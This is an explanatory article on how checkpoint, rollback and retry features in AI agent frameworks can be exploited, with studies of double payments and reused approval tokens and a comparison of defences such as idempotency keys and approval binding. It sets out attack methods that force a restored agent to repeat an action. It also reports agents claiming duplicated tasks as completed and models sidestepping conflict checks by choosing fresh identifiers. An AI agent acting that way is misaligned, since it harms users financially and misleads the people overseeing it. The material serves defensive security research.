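# Undo, retry and replay features of AI agents as targets of attack

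## How agents save, retry and restore their work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling other software. A program called the framework gives the model its instructions, carries out each tool call (a request to outside software, such as a payment service or a file editor) and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step. Some tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Any tool call may fail, so many frameworks can retry a failed step, save the agent's progress and return to an earlier point. Coding assistants let users return to an earlier point with an undo command.

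People have reason to want these features. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey commissioned by the software company Kore.ai in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported revenue lost to agent failures. But an undo restores only the records that the framework saved. It can remove a payment from the agent's records while the bank's records still show it, and attackers can exploit that difference. Several published attacks need no break-in because they use the recovery feature as designed.

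### One invoice, step by step

Wu and colleagues modeled one of their test cases, an invoice payment, on a banking task in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security. The agent verifies the invoice, gets a user's approval, submits the payment, checks the receipt and records the transaction.

If the verification service does not answer, the framework or the model tries again. This does little harm because verification only reads data, but each attempt costs money, and without an effective limit the repeated calls become a retry loop. The model may also abandon the check and go on to the payment. This failure is called protection loss, in which the agent takes a sensitive action without the scan, backup or access check that the task required.

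Next, the user approves the payment. This is meant as a single-use approval, a permission for one action, once. Its protection against reuse depends on its binding, the tie between the approval and the exact action, object, version and target that the user had in view. An approval bound to one invoice number, amount and payee cannot be reused for another invoice, but a bare "approved" in the agent's notes can be. When the approval step finishes, the framework writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of some of the agent's state from which work can resume.

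The agent then pays and asks a separate service for the receipt. In the workflow that Wu and colleagues tested, these two actions form one step, and the framework saves only after the whole step finishes. If the receipt request fails, the latest checkpoint is still the one from the approval. Going back to it is called a rollback, whether a user clicks undo or the framework does it automatically after a crash. Running the later steps again is called re-execution. The restored agent has a valid approval but no record of the payment, although the bank has already moved the money. The payment is an external effect, a change that rollback does not undo, so without a further safeguard the agent pays twice.

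Agent memory consists of notes, facts and preferences that an agent stores and retrieves in later sessions, such as a supplier's usual account number. Attackers can poison this memory, which means planting false or malicious content in state that the agent will later trust. Whether a rollback affects the memory depends on where the framework keeps it. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, saves the state of each conversation or run, called a thread, in one system. It keeps facts and preferences that agents need across threads in another, called the store. Rolling back a thread does not change the store.

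### Three kinds of checkpoint

The recovery boundary separates the state that a checkpoint restores from the state that it doesn't. Wu and colleagues define it formally by treating an agent system as a set *P* of parts that change independently, such as the conversation, the project files and a running tool. A checkpoint covers some subset *K* of those parts. After a rollback, the parts in *K* return to their saved state, while the other parts keep their current state or restart from a different one. The outside world, *W*, stays as it is at the time of the rollback, even if the checkpoint covers every part (*K* = *P*). Work then resumes from a mixture of states that may never have existed at any one moment.

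Across twelve systems, they found three usual places for the boundary.

**Framework state.** LangGraph and CrewAI save the state that the framework itself manages. A LangGraph developer lays out a task as a graph of nodes, each of which might call a model or a tool, and the framework runs them in rounds called super-steps. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that the framework takes a snapshot at each super-step. The snapshot holds the messages, the intermediate results and the list of work still to run. After a restore, nodes before the checkpoint keep their saved results and later nodes run again. LangChain warns that this repeats model calls and requests to outside services, possibly with different results. Pauses for human approval can also repeat. The agent asks the user again after a rollback to a point before the approval, but reuses the saved answer after a rollback to a later point.

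CrewAI organises agents into teams with assigned tasks. By default it saves a checkpoint when a task finishes, and it skips finished tasks on a restore. Checkpoints include the agents' memory and any guardrails written as text, but not guardrails written as program code. The code guardrails do not run after a restore unless the developer attaches them again. An automatic save can fail while the run continues, with only a log entry to record the failure, so the newest checkpoint may be older than the developer thinks. Neither framework saves the project's files or the programs running on the machine.

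**Workspace files.** Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding assistant that works inside a code editor, each save project files in a hidden repository separate from the user's version history. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes takes snapshots only if the user turns them on, and does so before file edits and certain destructive commands. A full rollback normally restores the files that Hermes changed, keeps the user's edits and undoes the latest turn of the conversation. The agent's conclusions from earlier turns remain. Hermes skips files over 10 MB by default and does not snapshot files inside a container, an isolated environment for running programs.

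Cline saves after every tool use unless the user turns the feature off. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes restoring the files alone, the conversation alone, or both. Restoring only one deliberately leaves the files and conversation at different points in time, which is useful for trying a second approach to the same code. Cline tells users that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", which is fair for edits to project files but wrong for a payment. Neither Cline nor Hermes restores the memory of running programs, active services or files outside the workspace.

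**A whole sandbox.** E2B provides sandboxes, isolated cloud computers in which agents run programs. Its snapshots capture both the disk and the memory, including running processes, and a restore starts a new sandbox from that copy. The developer decides when to take a snapshot, and E2B suggests doing so before risky operations. This is the widest of the three boundaries, but it excludes other companies' services, as well as the framework's own state if the framework runs outside the sandbox. Taking a snapshot also cuts live connections, which outside programs must reopen. Developers can choose a lighter snapshot that saves only the sandbox's files, and the new sandbox then boots afresh without the old processes.

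Applied to the invoice task, the boundaries give different results for everything except the payment:

| State after a rollback | Framework checkpoint | Workspace checkpoint | Sandbox snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and recorded approval | Returns to the saved version | Hermes undoes the latest turn; Cline leaves the choice to the user | Returns only if it lives inside the sandbox |
| Invoice file in the project folder | Stays as it is | Returns to the saved version | Returns to the saved version |
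| Running programs | Stay as they are, or restart | Stay as they are, or restart | Return to the saved state |
| Long-term agent memory | Returns in CrewAI; stays in LangGraph's separate store | Stays, unless it is a file in the project | Returns only if it lives inside the sandbox |
| Payment at the bank | Stays | Stays | Stays |

A checkpoint can also contain more than a rollback restores. Replit, a platform for building applications with an agent, saves files, the conversation, agent memory and database contents in one checkpoint. But according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option.

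### Replay, rollback and the older remedies

Security engineers dealt with replay attacks long before agents existed. In these attacks, someone gets a system to accept a valid message, approval or credential a second time. For example, an attacker can resend a copy of a genuine payment order without forging anything. One remedy is a nonce, a number that the recipient accepts only once. Timestamps let the recipient reject old messages, although a copy that arrives quickly enough still passes. A server can also keep a record of used tokens. A signature alone does not prevent replay, because it proves who issued an approval but not whether anyone has already used it.

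A related difficulty is the output commit problem, in which a program restored after a crash cannot take back what it has already sent. The textbook remedy is to hold back each output until the program has saved enough to recover the state that produced it. A crash can still happen between sending an output and recording it as sent, so the program may send the output twice if it records after sending, or never send it if it records first.

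The recipient can close this gap with an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with a request and repeats with every retry. The key lets the recipient recognise a retry and return the first result instead of acting again. E2B supports such keys in its own programming interface, and a request fails with an error if the service cannot reach the key's record. The protection expires after a retention period, and the same key can then start a new operation.

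A rollback attack restores an older version of the recipient's own state. Trusted hardware isolates a sensitive program from the rest of the computer, but the program often has to keep its data on an ordinary disk that the attacker controls. Encryption and integrity checks stop the attacker from reading or altering the data, but not from handing back an older, genuine copy. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch et al., 2011) gives the example of a password checker whose state is rolled back to before the user changed the password.

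An obvious defence keeps a counter in protected hardware and compares it with a number in the saved state. But if the machine crashes after the counter moves and before the new state reaches the disk, no saved copy will match the counter and the program can never resume. Memoir instead keeps a short summary of the program's past requests in protected memory. After a crash, the program may restart from the previous copy, but only with the same request as before. This is safe because the program is deterministic, so the same state and request always produce the same result. The protection added 76 milliseconds to each request.

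Later, in *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) had several computers with Intel's SGX protection help one another detect old state, so that an attacker would have to reset all of them. Crooks, Howard and colleagues (2025) note that newer trusted hardware protects whole virtual machines but still does not stop an attacker from returning a disk to an earlier state after a crash.

Restoring a snapshot can cause harm even when nobody has tampered with it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a full snapshot copies its memory, including random numbers that programs have prepared but not yet used. Ristenpart and Yilek showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010) that browsers restored twice from one snapshot could produce the same "random" secret twice. Firefox sent an identical secret to two different web servers in all three trials when the user barely moved the mouse. Ristenpart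 and Yilek also recovered a web server's private signing key through the same kind of repetition.

### Why a restored agent does not repeat itself

Memoir and idempotency keys both assume that a program restored to an earlier state will make the same request again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACRFence* that agents break this assumption. Framework developers advise their users to make tool calls safe to retry, but a restored agent often has no stored request to resend. The model writes a new one from the restored conversation, and may change the wording or the reference number. If the reference number changes, a bank that uses it to detect duplicates will treat the retry as a new payment. This is the opposite of the problem with the virtual machines of 2010, which were unsafe because they repeated themselves too exactly.

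Setting the model's temperature to zero does not guarantee the same output on every run. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At zero, the model should always choose the token with the highest score, but Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding on graphics processors can still change the output. The processor computes each score by adding many rounded numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the total slightly. This can reverse a near tie between two tokens, and the model then generates the rest of the text from the changed token.

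Agents often diverge from their original run after being restored. Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five frameworks, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and repeated the relevant later steps three times with the restored state and outside conditions held fixed. In 1,174 of the 1,735 runs (67.7%), a repeat differed from the original in a way that could change the outcome of the task. This figure counts differences, not successful attacks. It also includes differences caused by ordinary random sampling, so it doesn't estimate the rate at temperature zero.

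A framework can restore a pending tool call without asking the model to generate it again. Tabnine's coding assistant, for example, stores the call in the checkpoint and proposes the same one after a restore. An idempotency key also stays the same if ordinary program code creates it and saves it before sending the request. The danger comes from identifying details that the model generates again each time.

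### Two kinds of attacker

In most attacks on recovery features, the attacker cannot alter the saved state. The attacker in Wu and colleagues' study knows the task and the public documentation, and can influence the agent's inputs, its instructions or a tool's responses. The attacker can also cause a failure that leads the user or framework to roll back, but cannot edit checkpoints, change the recovery code or forge an approval. Zheng and colleagues also consider an insider, such as an employee with legitimate access to the rewind feature who deliberately rewinds the agent. Encrypting or signing checkpoints does not stop these attacks, because the checkpoints are genuine and recovery works as designed. The framework and outside services need to catch them through checks made before the restored agent acts.

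Other attackers can alter the stored state. Memoir assumes an adversary who can change or delete anything on the disk, restore old versions of it, and cut the power at any moment. The equivalent for an agent is someone who can write to its checkpoint files or database, or who exploits a flaw in the storage code, such as the vulnerabilities in LangGraph's checkpoint storage. Some checkpoints can also affect which code runs. CrewAI's can name functions for the framework to load on a restore, though CrewAI blocks this by default and tells developers to allow it only for checkpoint files they trust. A signature can expose an altered checkpoint, but detecting an old, genuine one requires a separate freshness check, like the request summary in Memoir.

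Memory poisoning blurs this division because an attacker with no access to the memory database can still supply a document or tool result that leads the agent to write a false note itself. A signature on that note would prove only that the agent wrote it.

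## Payments made twice after a restored checkpoint

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The agent generates a UUID, a long random identifier, as the payment's reference, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then contacts a service that confirms receipts. Bob controls this service, and its malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored conversation shows no payment, so the agent pays again under a new UUID, and Bob ends up with 1,000 dollars.

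The bank in this example checks for duplicates only by reference. It can't rely on payee and amount alone, because legitimate payments often repeat both, as with monthly rent. The retry has a new reference, so the bank treats it as a second payment and records two valid transactions.

Bob needs no access to the bank, the user's account or the saved checkpoint. He can also repeat the attack, since each crash and restore produces another payment. An auditor who checks the bank's records one by one will find nothing wrong, because every transfer has its own reference.

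### Ten restored runs

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model. The bank was a simulated MCP server that detected duplicates by UUID. The checkpoint came between the verification step and the transfer. The agent paid twice in all ten restored runs and in none of the ten runs without a checkpoint.

The comparison is good evidence that restoring the agent caused the second payment, since the model did not pay twice on its own. But ten runs of one model give only a rough estimate of the rate. Ten out of ten is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

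The simulated bank is a bigger limitation. It let the model choose the reference, and the published description mentions no other defence against duplicates. A payment system might have stopped the second transfer if its own software created the reference, or if it flagged two identical transfers a minute apart. Zheng and colleagues also report no runs in which the restored agent kept its original reference. Such runs would have shown directly how many of the duplicates were caused by the new UUID.

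### Bug reports from twelve frameworks

To find out whether similar problems occur in practice, Zheng and colleagues collected at least 45 reports about twelve agent frameworks and tools. They found that none of the twelve guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Most of the reports, though, are complaints from users whose software had done something twice by accident, without any attack.

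Many of the accidents did not involve a restored checkpoint either. One CrewAI user reported that a team of agents ran twice every time it was called. An AutoGen user asked why the first step of a workflow ran twice. In LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, duplicate model requests reportedly doubled the token bill. The entry closest to the 500-dollar example is a forum post for n8n, a workflow automation tool, that offers a way to prevent duplicate card charges after retries. The main findings concern resuming, rewinding or undoing for only three of the twelve: LangGraph, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and the code editor Cursor. In Cursor, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of others.

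The survey includes one security advisory, which reports that the chat integration of the agent OpenClaw could process a message twice if someone sent it again. This is an ordinary replay attack that needs no rollback. The survey therefore shows that repeated actions are common and that developers have to prevent them themselves, but not that anyone has stolen money this way.

The frameworks' current documentation mostly presents the behaviour as a known limit. In the LangGraph report that Zheng and colleagues cite, a user asked that a paused step not be rerun until someone had answered all of its pauses. A maintainer confirmed the problem and called it architecturally difficult to fix. LangChain's *Interrupts* now says that a node restarts from its beginning after a pause for human input, so any code before the pause runs again and can create duplicate records. It advises developers to put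 such actions after the pause or in a separate node. An answer in the company's forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* calls the restart intentional and says that a node's code has no supported way to detect that it is resuming.

Google's documentation for ADK warns that a rewind does not manage external dependencies. The log keeps the rewound steps for auditing, but the framework leaves them out of what it next sends to the model. The log may therefore contain a record of the first payment that the model never sees. Claude's checkpoints cover even less. According to Anthropic's *file checkpointing*, they track changes that the agent makes to local files with its editing tools, but not remote files or changes made through shell commands.

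In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often such accidents do harm, which bug reports cannot show because nobody reports the recoveries that went well. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents act by writing code, and looked for cases where a block of code failed after some of its actions had taken effect and the agent then rewrote the code and carried on. Of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. Twenty of these repeated an action, four deleted something the user already had, and six did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. Adjusted for how they drew the sample, the rate of harmful recoveries was 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

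Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, and more than half came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b. The agents could also still see the error message and their earlier code, which an agent restored to a point before the payment cannot.

An agent that repeats an action may not tell the user. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services whose replies sometimes failed or arrived late. In 90% of the runs with a duplicated action, the agent reported the task as completed.

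### Two payments under one approval

Wu and colleagues give a second demonstration with an invoice workflow they built in LangGraph. The payment service is trustworthy and the user's approval is genuine. The attacker controls only the remote service that supplies the receipt, and can observe when a payment has gone through. Because the payment and the receipt request share one node, the attacker can return a failure before LangGraph saves the payment. When the workflow resumes from the earlier checkpoint, it pays again under the same approval.

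| Moment | Latest checkpoint | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| The user has approved the invoice | Approved, not paid | No payment |
| The agent has paid and requests the receipt | Approved, not paid | One payment |
| The receipt request fails and the framework recovers | Approved, not paid | One payment |
| The node runs again | Approved, not paid, until the node finishes | Two payments |

In the 500-dollar transfer, Zheng and colleagues' bank had duplicate detection, but the new reference bypassed it. In the LangGraph workflow, the repeated request had no stable identifier, so the payment service had nothing to compare. This difference matters for the repair. Wu and colleagues present the double payment as one worked case and give no success rate over repeated trials.

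A better-designed workflow would stop this attacker. LangChain's *Functional API overview* advises developers to give each action with outside effects its own task, a unit of work whose result LangGraph saves when it finishes. If the payment had its own task, LangGraph would save the result before the agent contacted the receipt service, so a failed receipt would no longer cause a second payment. The payment could still run twice if the machine crashed after the bank moved the money but before LangGraph saved the result, because LangGraph may rerun a task that started but did not finish. A user could also choose to go back to the approval checkpoint, which would run the payment step again.

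### Pay first or save first

The problem arises when the framework has not yet saved a payment, so a developer might try saving before paying. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created or changed resources. One version of each workflow acted and then saved, and the other saved and then acted. In both versions, they caused a recoverable failure between the two operations and resumed from the latest checkpoint. They counted the recovery as failed if the agent repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that had not.

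| Type of action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

The output commit problem can cause either a double payment or a missed one. If the agent pays before the framework saves, an interruption between the two steps leaves the latest checkpoint showing an unpaid invoice, and the agent pays it again. If the framework saves first, the checkpoint shows a paid invoice, so the agent moves on and the supplier gets nothing. Moving the save closer to the payment shortens the interval but cannot remove it, because the bank and the framework write to separate databases.

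The percentages are high because the test placed a failure in the interval every time, so they don't measure how often a random crash would fall there. But an attacker doesn't have to depend on chance if the agent calls the attacker's service during that interval.

Developers sometimes have to choose whether an interrupted step may be repeated or left undone. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers both options in its software for long-running workflows. By default, a step runs at least once, but developers can instead specify that it runs at most once. AWS recommends the second setting for charging a payment card or sending a one-off text message. This makes sense for payments to a dishonest payee, because a supplier who receives nothing will complain, but Bob will not report the extra 500 dollars.

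### Checking before paying again

LangChain suggests making an unfinished task safe to repeat by checking for an existing result before acting or by using an idempotency key. Checking works well if the payment is already visible. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs where the service had acted but its reply was lost. After the timeout, they checked what had happened and found the completed action.

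If a checkpoint dates from before a payment, the restored conversation contains no timeout or other sign of the attempt, so the agent may have no reason to check whether it has already paid. Li did not test restored checkpoints, so the 0.5% figure probably does not apply to them. The framework would have to make this check itself after every restore.

Checking also fails if the original request is still on its way, and Li proves that an agent that always completes its task cannot avoid this. Suppose a payment request times out. Either the request is lost and the bank will never carry it out, or the bank will carry it out after a delay *δ*. A new payment appears in the bank's list of transactions only after a lag *λ*. To complete its task, the agent must resend a lost request within some time *T*. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the list looks the same in both cases until the agent resends.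 The agent therefore also resends a request that is merely late, and the bank makes both payments.

A bank could solve this by guaranteeing that no request takes longer than some limit *Δ*. The agent would then wait for *Δ* + *λ* before checking. Li notes that few services publish such a limit. In tests with delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking completed 84% of tasks without a duplicate or an omission, and those tasks took an average of 50 simulated minutes. When the framework automatically attached idempotency keys, agents completed 94% of tasks without either error, and those tasks took an average of 1.5 simulated minutes.

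### A key that outlasts the rollback

An idempotency key prevents both demonstrated attacks if the framework creates it and the payment service honours it. After a restore, the framework attaches the original key to the new request regardless of what the model has written, so the service recognises the request as a retry.

The framework must save the key where the rollback will not erase it. If the framework creates the key after the checkpoint and keeps it only in the conversation, the rollback erases it along with the record of the payment, as it did the model's UUID. In the invoice workflow, the framework could create the key when the user approves the payment, so that the checkpoint contains both the approval and the key.

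In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested keys of this kind by crashing an agent system at chosen points and then replaying the action. Three simpler configurations without keys each repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials. The full system, in which the agent's software assigned the key and the target service checked it, never repeated the action. It had other safeguards, including a ledger of actions, but a version without the ledger also produced no duplicates in 300 trials. This suggests that the key was mainly responsible for preventing them. Xu replayed stored model responses, so the trials did not test what happens when a restored model writes a different request.

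*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, reports a smaller test in which the agent's process failed after an outside service had completed the third of six stages but before the agent could record it. Without a journal of completed work, the agent repeated three stages in each of six runs. With a journal and a service that recognised stable keys, it finished all six runs without repeating a stage.

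### Why the model should not choose the key

Models often use idempotency keys correctly when a service accepts them. Li gave every write operation in the simulated services an optional key, and the agents supplied one in 98% of runs without any change to their instructions. The overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Among retries of requests still in progress, 432 reused the original key and none caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from 56 retries where the first attempt had no key and two where the agent made a new key. Li recommends that the framework assign one key to each intended action and override any other key the model supplies.

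Other studies found models less dependable. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how models chose to recover from a timeout when a valid key was available. Two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key in all 40 decisions under every prompt wording. A third, Luna, reused it in either 39 or only 10 of 40 decisions, depending on how the prompt described a second, invalid key. The retry rules were the same in both cases.

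Trofimov and Novikov ran a pilot in which a model had to give each action an identifier. In 17 continued runs, the identifiers did not measurably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated actions new ones. When the software reported a conflict with completed work, the model avoided the conflict by choosing another identifier. The pilot used one small model and one prompt. Trofimov and Novikov also cite *Rubicon*, a separate study in which agents changed the identifier in 29 of 66 recoveries.

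A framework can calculate the key from the request instead of asking the model for it. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends combining the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the inputs are the same. AWS warns against timestamps and UUIDs generated at retry time, the mistake in the 500-dollar example. But a hash of the whole request still changes if the restored model rewords a payment note. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a narrower method, in which the tool's definition names the fields that determine the key. For an invoice, these might be the supplier, the invoice number and the amount.

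This method can also block actions that the user wants. Trofimov and Novikov checked how keys based on content would have performed in their recorded runs. Depending on which fields the keys used, they would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. They would also have matched at least 250 actions that the tasks required, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had emptied. A rent payment could be blocked too, because this month's transfer may look exactly like last month's.

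Giving each intended action an identifier avoids that confusion, but the framework then has to detect when a rewritten request belongs to an earlier intended action. This is fairly easy in a fixed workflow, where the payment step stays the same after a restore, but much harder when the model chooses every step and may reach the payment by another route. Zheng and colleagues propose a tool, ACRFence, that uses a second model to make this judgement, but they have not evaluated it.

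### Where keys stop helping

The key only works if the outside service supports it, and many services don't. A framework can attach a key to every request, but a service that ignores the key will still act twice when a request is repeated. Li modelled the simulated services on common industry practice. In their original form, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted keys, while the services for email, support tickets and software deployments did not.

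Keys also expire. The services in *RetryBench* guarantee to store a key for 24 hours, and *Agent-First Tool API* has the same default. LangGraph keeps checkpoints indefinitely unless the developer sets a time limit. A user who restores a checkpoint from last week can therefore repeat a payment even if the framework has kept the original key and the bank once recognised it.

An agent can avoid repeating an action without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. Xu tested a version that kept the keys and the ledger but did not check unfinished actions with the target service after a crash. It produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had succeeded. The full system checked with the service and resolved such cases, but with all its safeguards it handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the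 simplest configuration. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to deliberately stop an agent just after it acts and see what it does on recovery. The agent should return the recorded result, bring the outside service to the same final state, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown.

An idempotency key protects only against repeats of the same action. If someone rewinds an agent to just after an approval and directs it to pay a different person, the payment is new and correctly gets a new key. The bank's duplicate detection does not check whether the old approval should still count, so that requires a separate check.

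## Approvals that work a second time

In the other attack that Zheng and colleagues tested, an employee asks an agent to delete a customer's data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. A manager approves, and the agent receives a single-use token, a piece of signed data that it presents to the deletion service as proof of the approval. The agent deletes the data, and the token should no longer work. But the employee rewinds the agent to the moment just after the approval, so it has the token again and no record of using it. When the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data, the agent presents the same token.

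Zheng and colleagues call this authority resurrection. In their tests with a simulated approval service, the reuse succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only the token's signature. When the service kept a record of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but chance plays little part because a genuine token's signature is just as valid the second time. The tests don't show how many real services check only the signature.

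An auditor could easily miss the second deletion because the manager's approval of a deletion is in one log and the agent's deletions are in another. The discrepancy appears only when someone compares the two.

The token also had a weakness unrelated to rollback. It worked for a customer the manager had never considered, so the service was not checking whose data the approval covered. A record of used tokens would not fix this by itself, because the token could be used on the wrong customer the first time. Naming the customer in the approval would not be enough either, because a payment approval that names the payee can still be used to pay that payee twice.

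### What an approval has to cover

Two studies define formally what an approval should be bound to. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, lists seven fields: the person who approved, the agent, the session, the tool, its arguments, the scope of the permission and an expiry time. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, also include the target and a budget, which is the number of times the action may happen. The invoice task shows why each element matters:

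| Element | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Action | Approval to check an invoice also permits paying it |
| Arguments | The amount changes after the user has approved |
| Target | The payment goes out from a different account |
| Environment | The approved command does something else because its settings or files have changed |
| Requester | Another agent, or a later session, uses the approval |
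| Time | An approval from last year still works |
| Number of uses | One approval pays the invoice twice |

Wang built a prototype that checks the seven fields and applied it to 118 recorded runs of Claude Code. The runs involved no attacker, only ordinary tasks in projects Wang had set up to expose gaps. The prototype stopped every case in which an agent or session used another's approval. The evidence for sessions is weaker because Wang constructed the mismatch instead of recording an approval in one real session and its use in the next.

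### Three flaws in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands on its operator's machines. A central program, the gateway, sends commands to paired machines called nodes, and the operator can require approval before a command runs. Three advisories from early March 2026 describe flaws in which one of the elements above was missing.

OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that OpenClaw's approvals did not identify the node, or machine, they were for. An approval for one node could therefore work on another under the same gateway. OpenClaw now stores the node's identity with the approval and refuses to run the command on any other node.

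OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) describes approvals that did not always cover environment variables, which are settings passed to a program at startup that can change what it does. An approval could therefore be valid for a second run with different settings. The repaired version compares the command, working directory, agent, session and a hash of the environment with the values bound to the approval. If those values are missing or don't match, the command does not run.

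The remaining flaw is the chat replay from Zheng and colleagues' survey. Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, sends OpenClaw signed notifications called webhooks. According to OSV's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026), OpenClaw checked the signatures but kept no lasting record of the messages it had processed. It could accept a copy of an old message after a time limit had passed or the program had restarted. The fix adds a permanent record that OpenClaw checks before acting on a message.

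| Advisory | Missing element | Severity (0 to 10) | Versions with the flaw | First version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj | Target machine | 6.9, medium | Up to 2026.2.22-2 | 2026.2.23 |
| GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2 (CVE-2026-32058) | Environment | 2.6, low | Up to 2026.2.25 | 2026.2.26 |
| GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w (CVE-2026-28449) | Number of uses | 5.3, medium | Up to 2026.2.24 | 2026.2.25 |

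The severity scores depend heavily on what the assessor assumes. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32058* (2026) records two scores for the environment flaw. VulnCheck, the company that registered the flaw, gave it 2.6, assuming that an attack would be complex and require user action. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assumed neither and gave it 6.5. For the webhook flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-28449* lists a VulnCheck score of 6.3, slightly above the advisory's.

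### Who could have used these flaws

The advisory on the environment flaw lists three preconditions: the operator runs commands through a node, the operator relies on approvals to guarantee what runs there, and the attacker has access to an approval's identifier in the same context. Most single-operator installations do not meet these conditions.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* also describes a gateway and its nodes as one domain under one operator or one mutually trusting team. It calls approvals "guardrails for operator intent", not a barrier between hostile users, who need separate gateways. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway and nodes without asking for approval, so a default installation has no approvals to reuse.

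This explains the low score, but it also limits what an organisation can expect from such approvals. The employee in the deletion example is a trusted team member, and the manager's approval exists to restrain such people. A company that wants approvals to control its own staff needs a service that enforces them independently of the agent's operator.

There is no public evidence that anyone has exploited the three flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the environment flaw in its assessment of 23 March 2026. In May, a statistical forecast in GCVE's record put the chance of exploitation at about 0.03%. Cybersecurity Help's *Incorrect authorization in OpenClaw* (2026) listed no public exploit as of 1 May for the flaw that let approvals work on other machines. NVD's entry on the webhook flaw mentions no attacks.

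### The environment is the hardest part to bind

OpenClaw's developers had to return to the problem several times. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes approvals that covered a script's name but not its contents, which could change before the script ran. In April, OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026) reported that the approval check and the program that ran commands treated some environment variable names differently, so the binding could omit those variables. The most serious flaw of the group, with a score of 7.7, followed in July. OSV's *CVE-2026-62228* (2026) explains that differences between the gateway's environment and a node's let less trusted callers exceed their permissions. Version 2026.6.5 fixed the flaw.

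*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces many such flaws to one assumption, that the text of a command is enough to establish what it will do. The paper counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, 77 of which concerned the component that decides which commands may run.

OpenClaw now prepares a complete plan of the command before asking for approval, and later runs that stored plan. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* says that the gateway rejects the run if the caller has since changed the command, directory, agent or session. For scripts, OpenClaw also tries to bind the approval to one file, and refuses to run the script if that file has changed. The documentation calls this "best-effort", since a script can load other files the check does not cover.

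In one of Wang's tests, the user had approved a command that saves changes to a project's version history. The project had a setting, common among developers, that adds every changed file before each save. In 45% of 20 runs (95% interval 26% to 66%), the agent ran exactly the approved command and also saved an edit that the approval was not meant to cover. Checking the seven fields made no significant difference, because all seven matched. The extra change came from a program that the approved command had started, which a check on the tool call cannot detect. Sandboxing limits this kind of damage better than a more detailed approval does.

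Binding also does little good if the user misunderstands the request. An agent that has read malicious instructions may describe a harmful action as a harmless one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes that trusted software display the action itself instead of the agent's description. It replayed attacks from AgentDojo with a simulated approver that compared the entire display with the expected text. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time under the weakest designs and 3% under the strongest. The attacks that succeeded against designs with binding used web requests that the policy allowed without approval. A real user will probably read less carefully than the simulated approver.

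### One record for both kinds of replay

The three OpenClaw flaws in the table allow ordinary replays, which don't require a rollback. In authority resurrection, the rollback restores the used token to the agent's state, so nobody has to steal or copy anything.

In both cases, the service receives a genuine token that it has already accepted. If it keeps a record of used approvals, it can refuse the token however it came back. The record must be outside the agent, because rolling back the agent would otherwise erase it. It must also survive a restart, which OpenClaw's protection against repeated webhooks did not. The service has to keep each entry for as long as the approval would otherwise remain valid.

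Recording used tokens does not prevent a repeated action if the agent can get a new token for an old approval. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who confirms one transfer of 500 dollars. The agent receives a token and makes the transfer, but the bank's reply gets lost, so the agent asks for authorization again. If the issuer records only that the first token has been used, it may issue a second one, and the agent then pays twice, using each token once.

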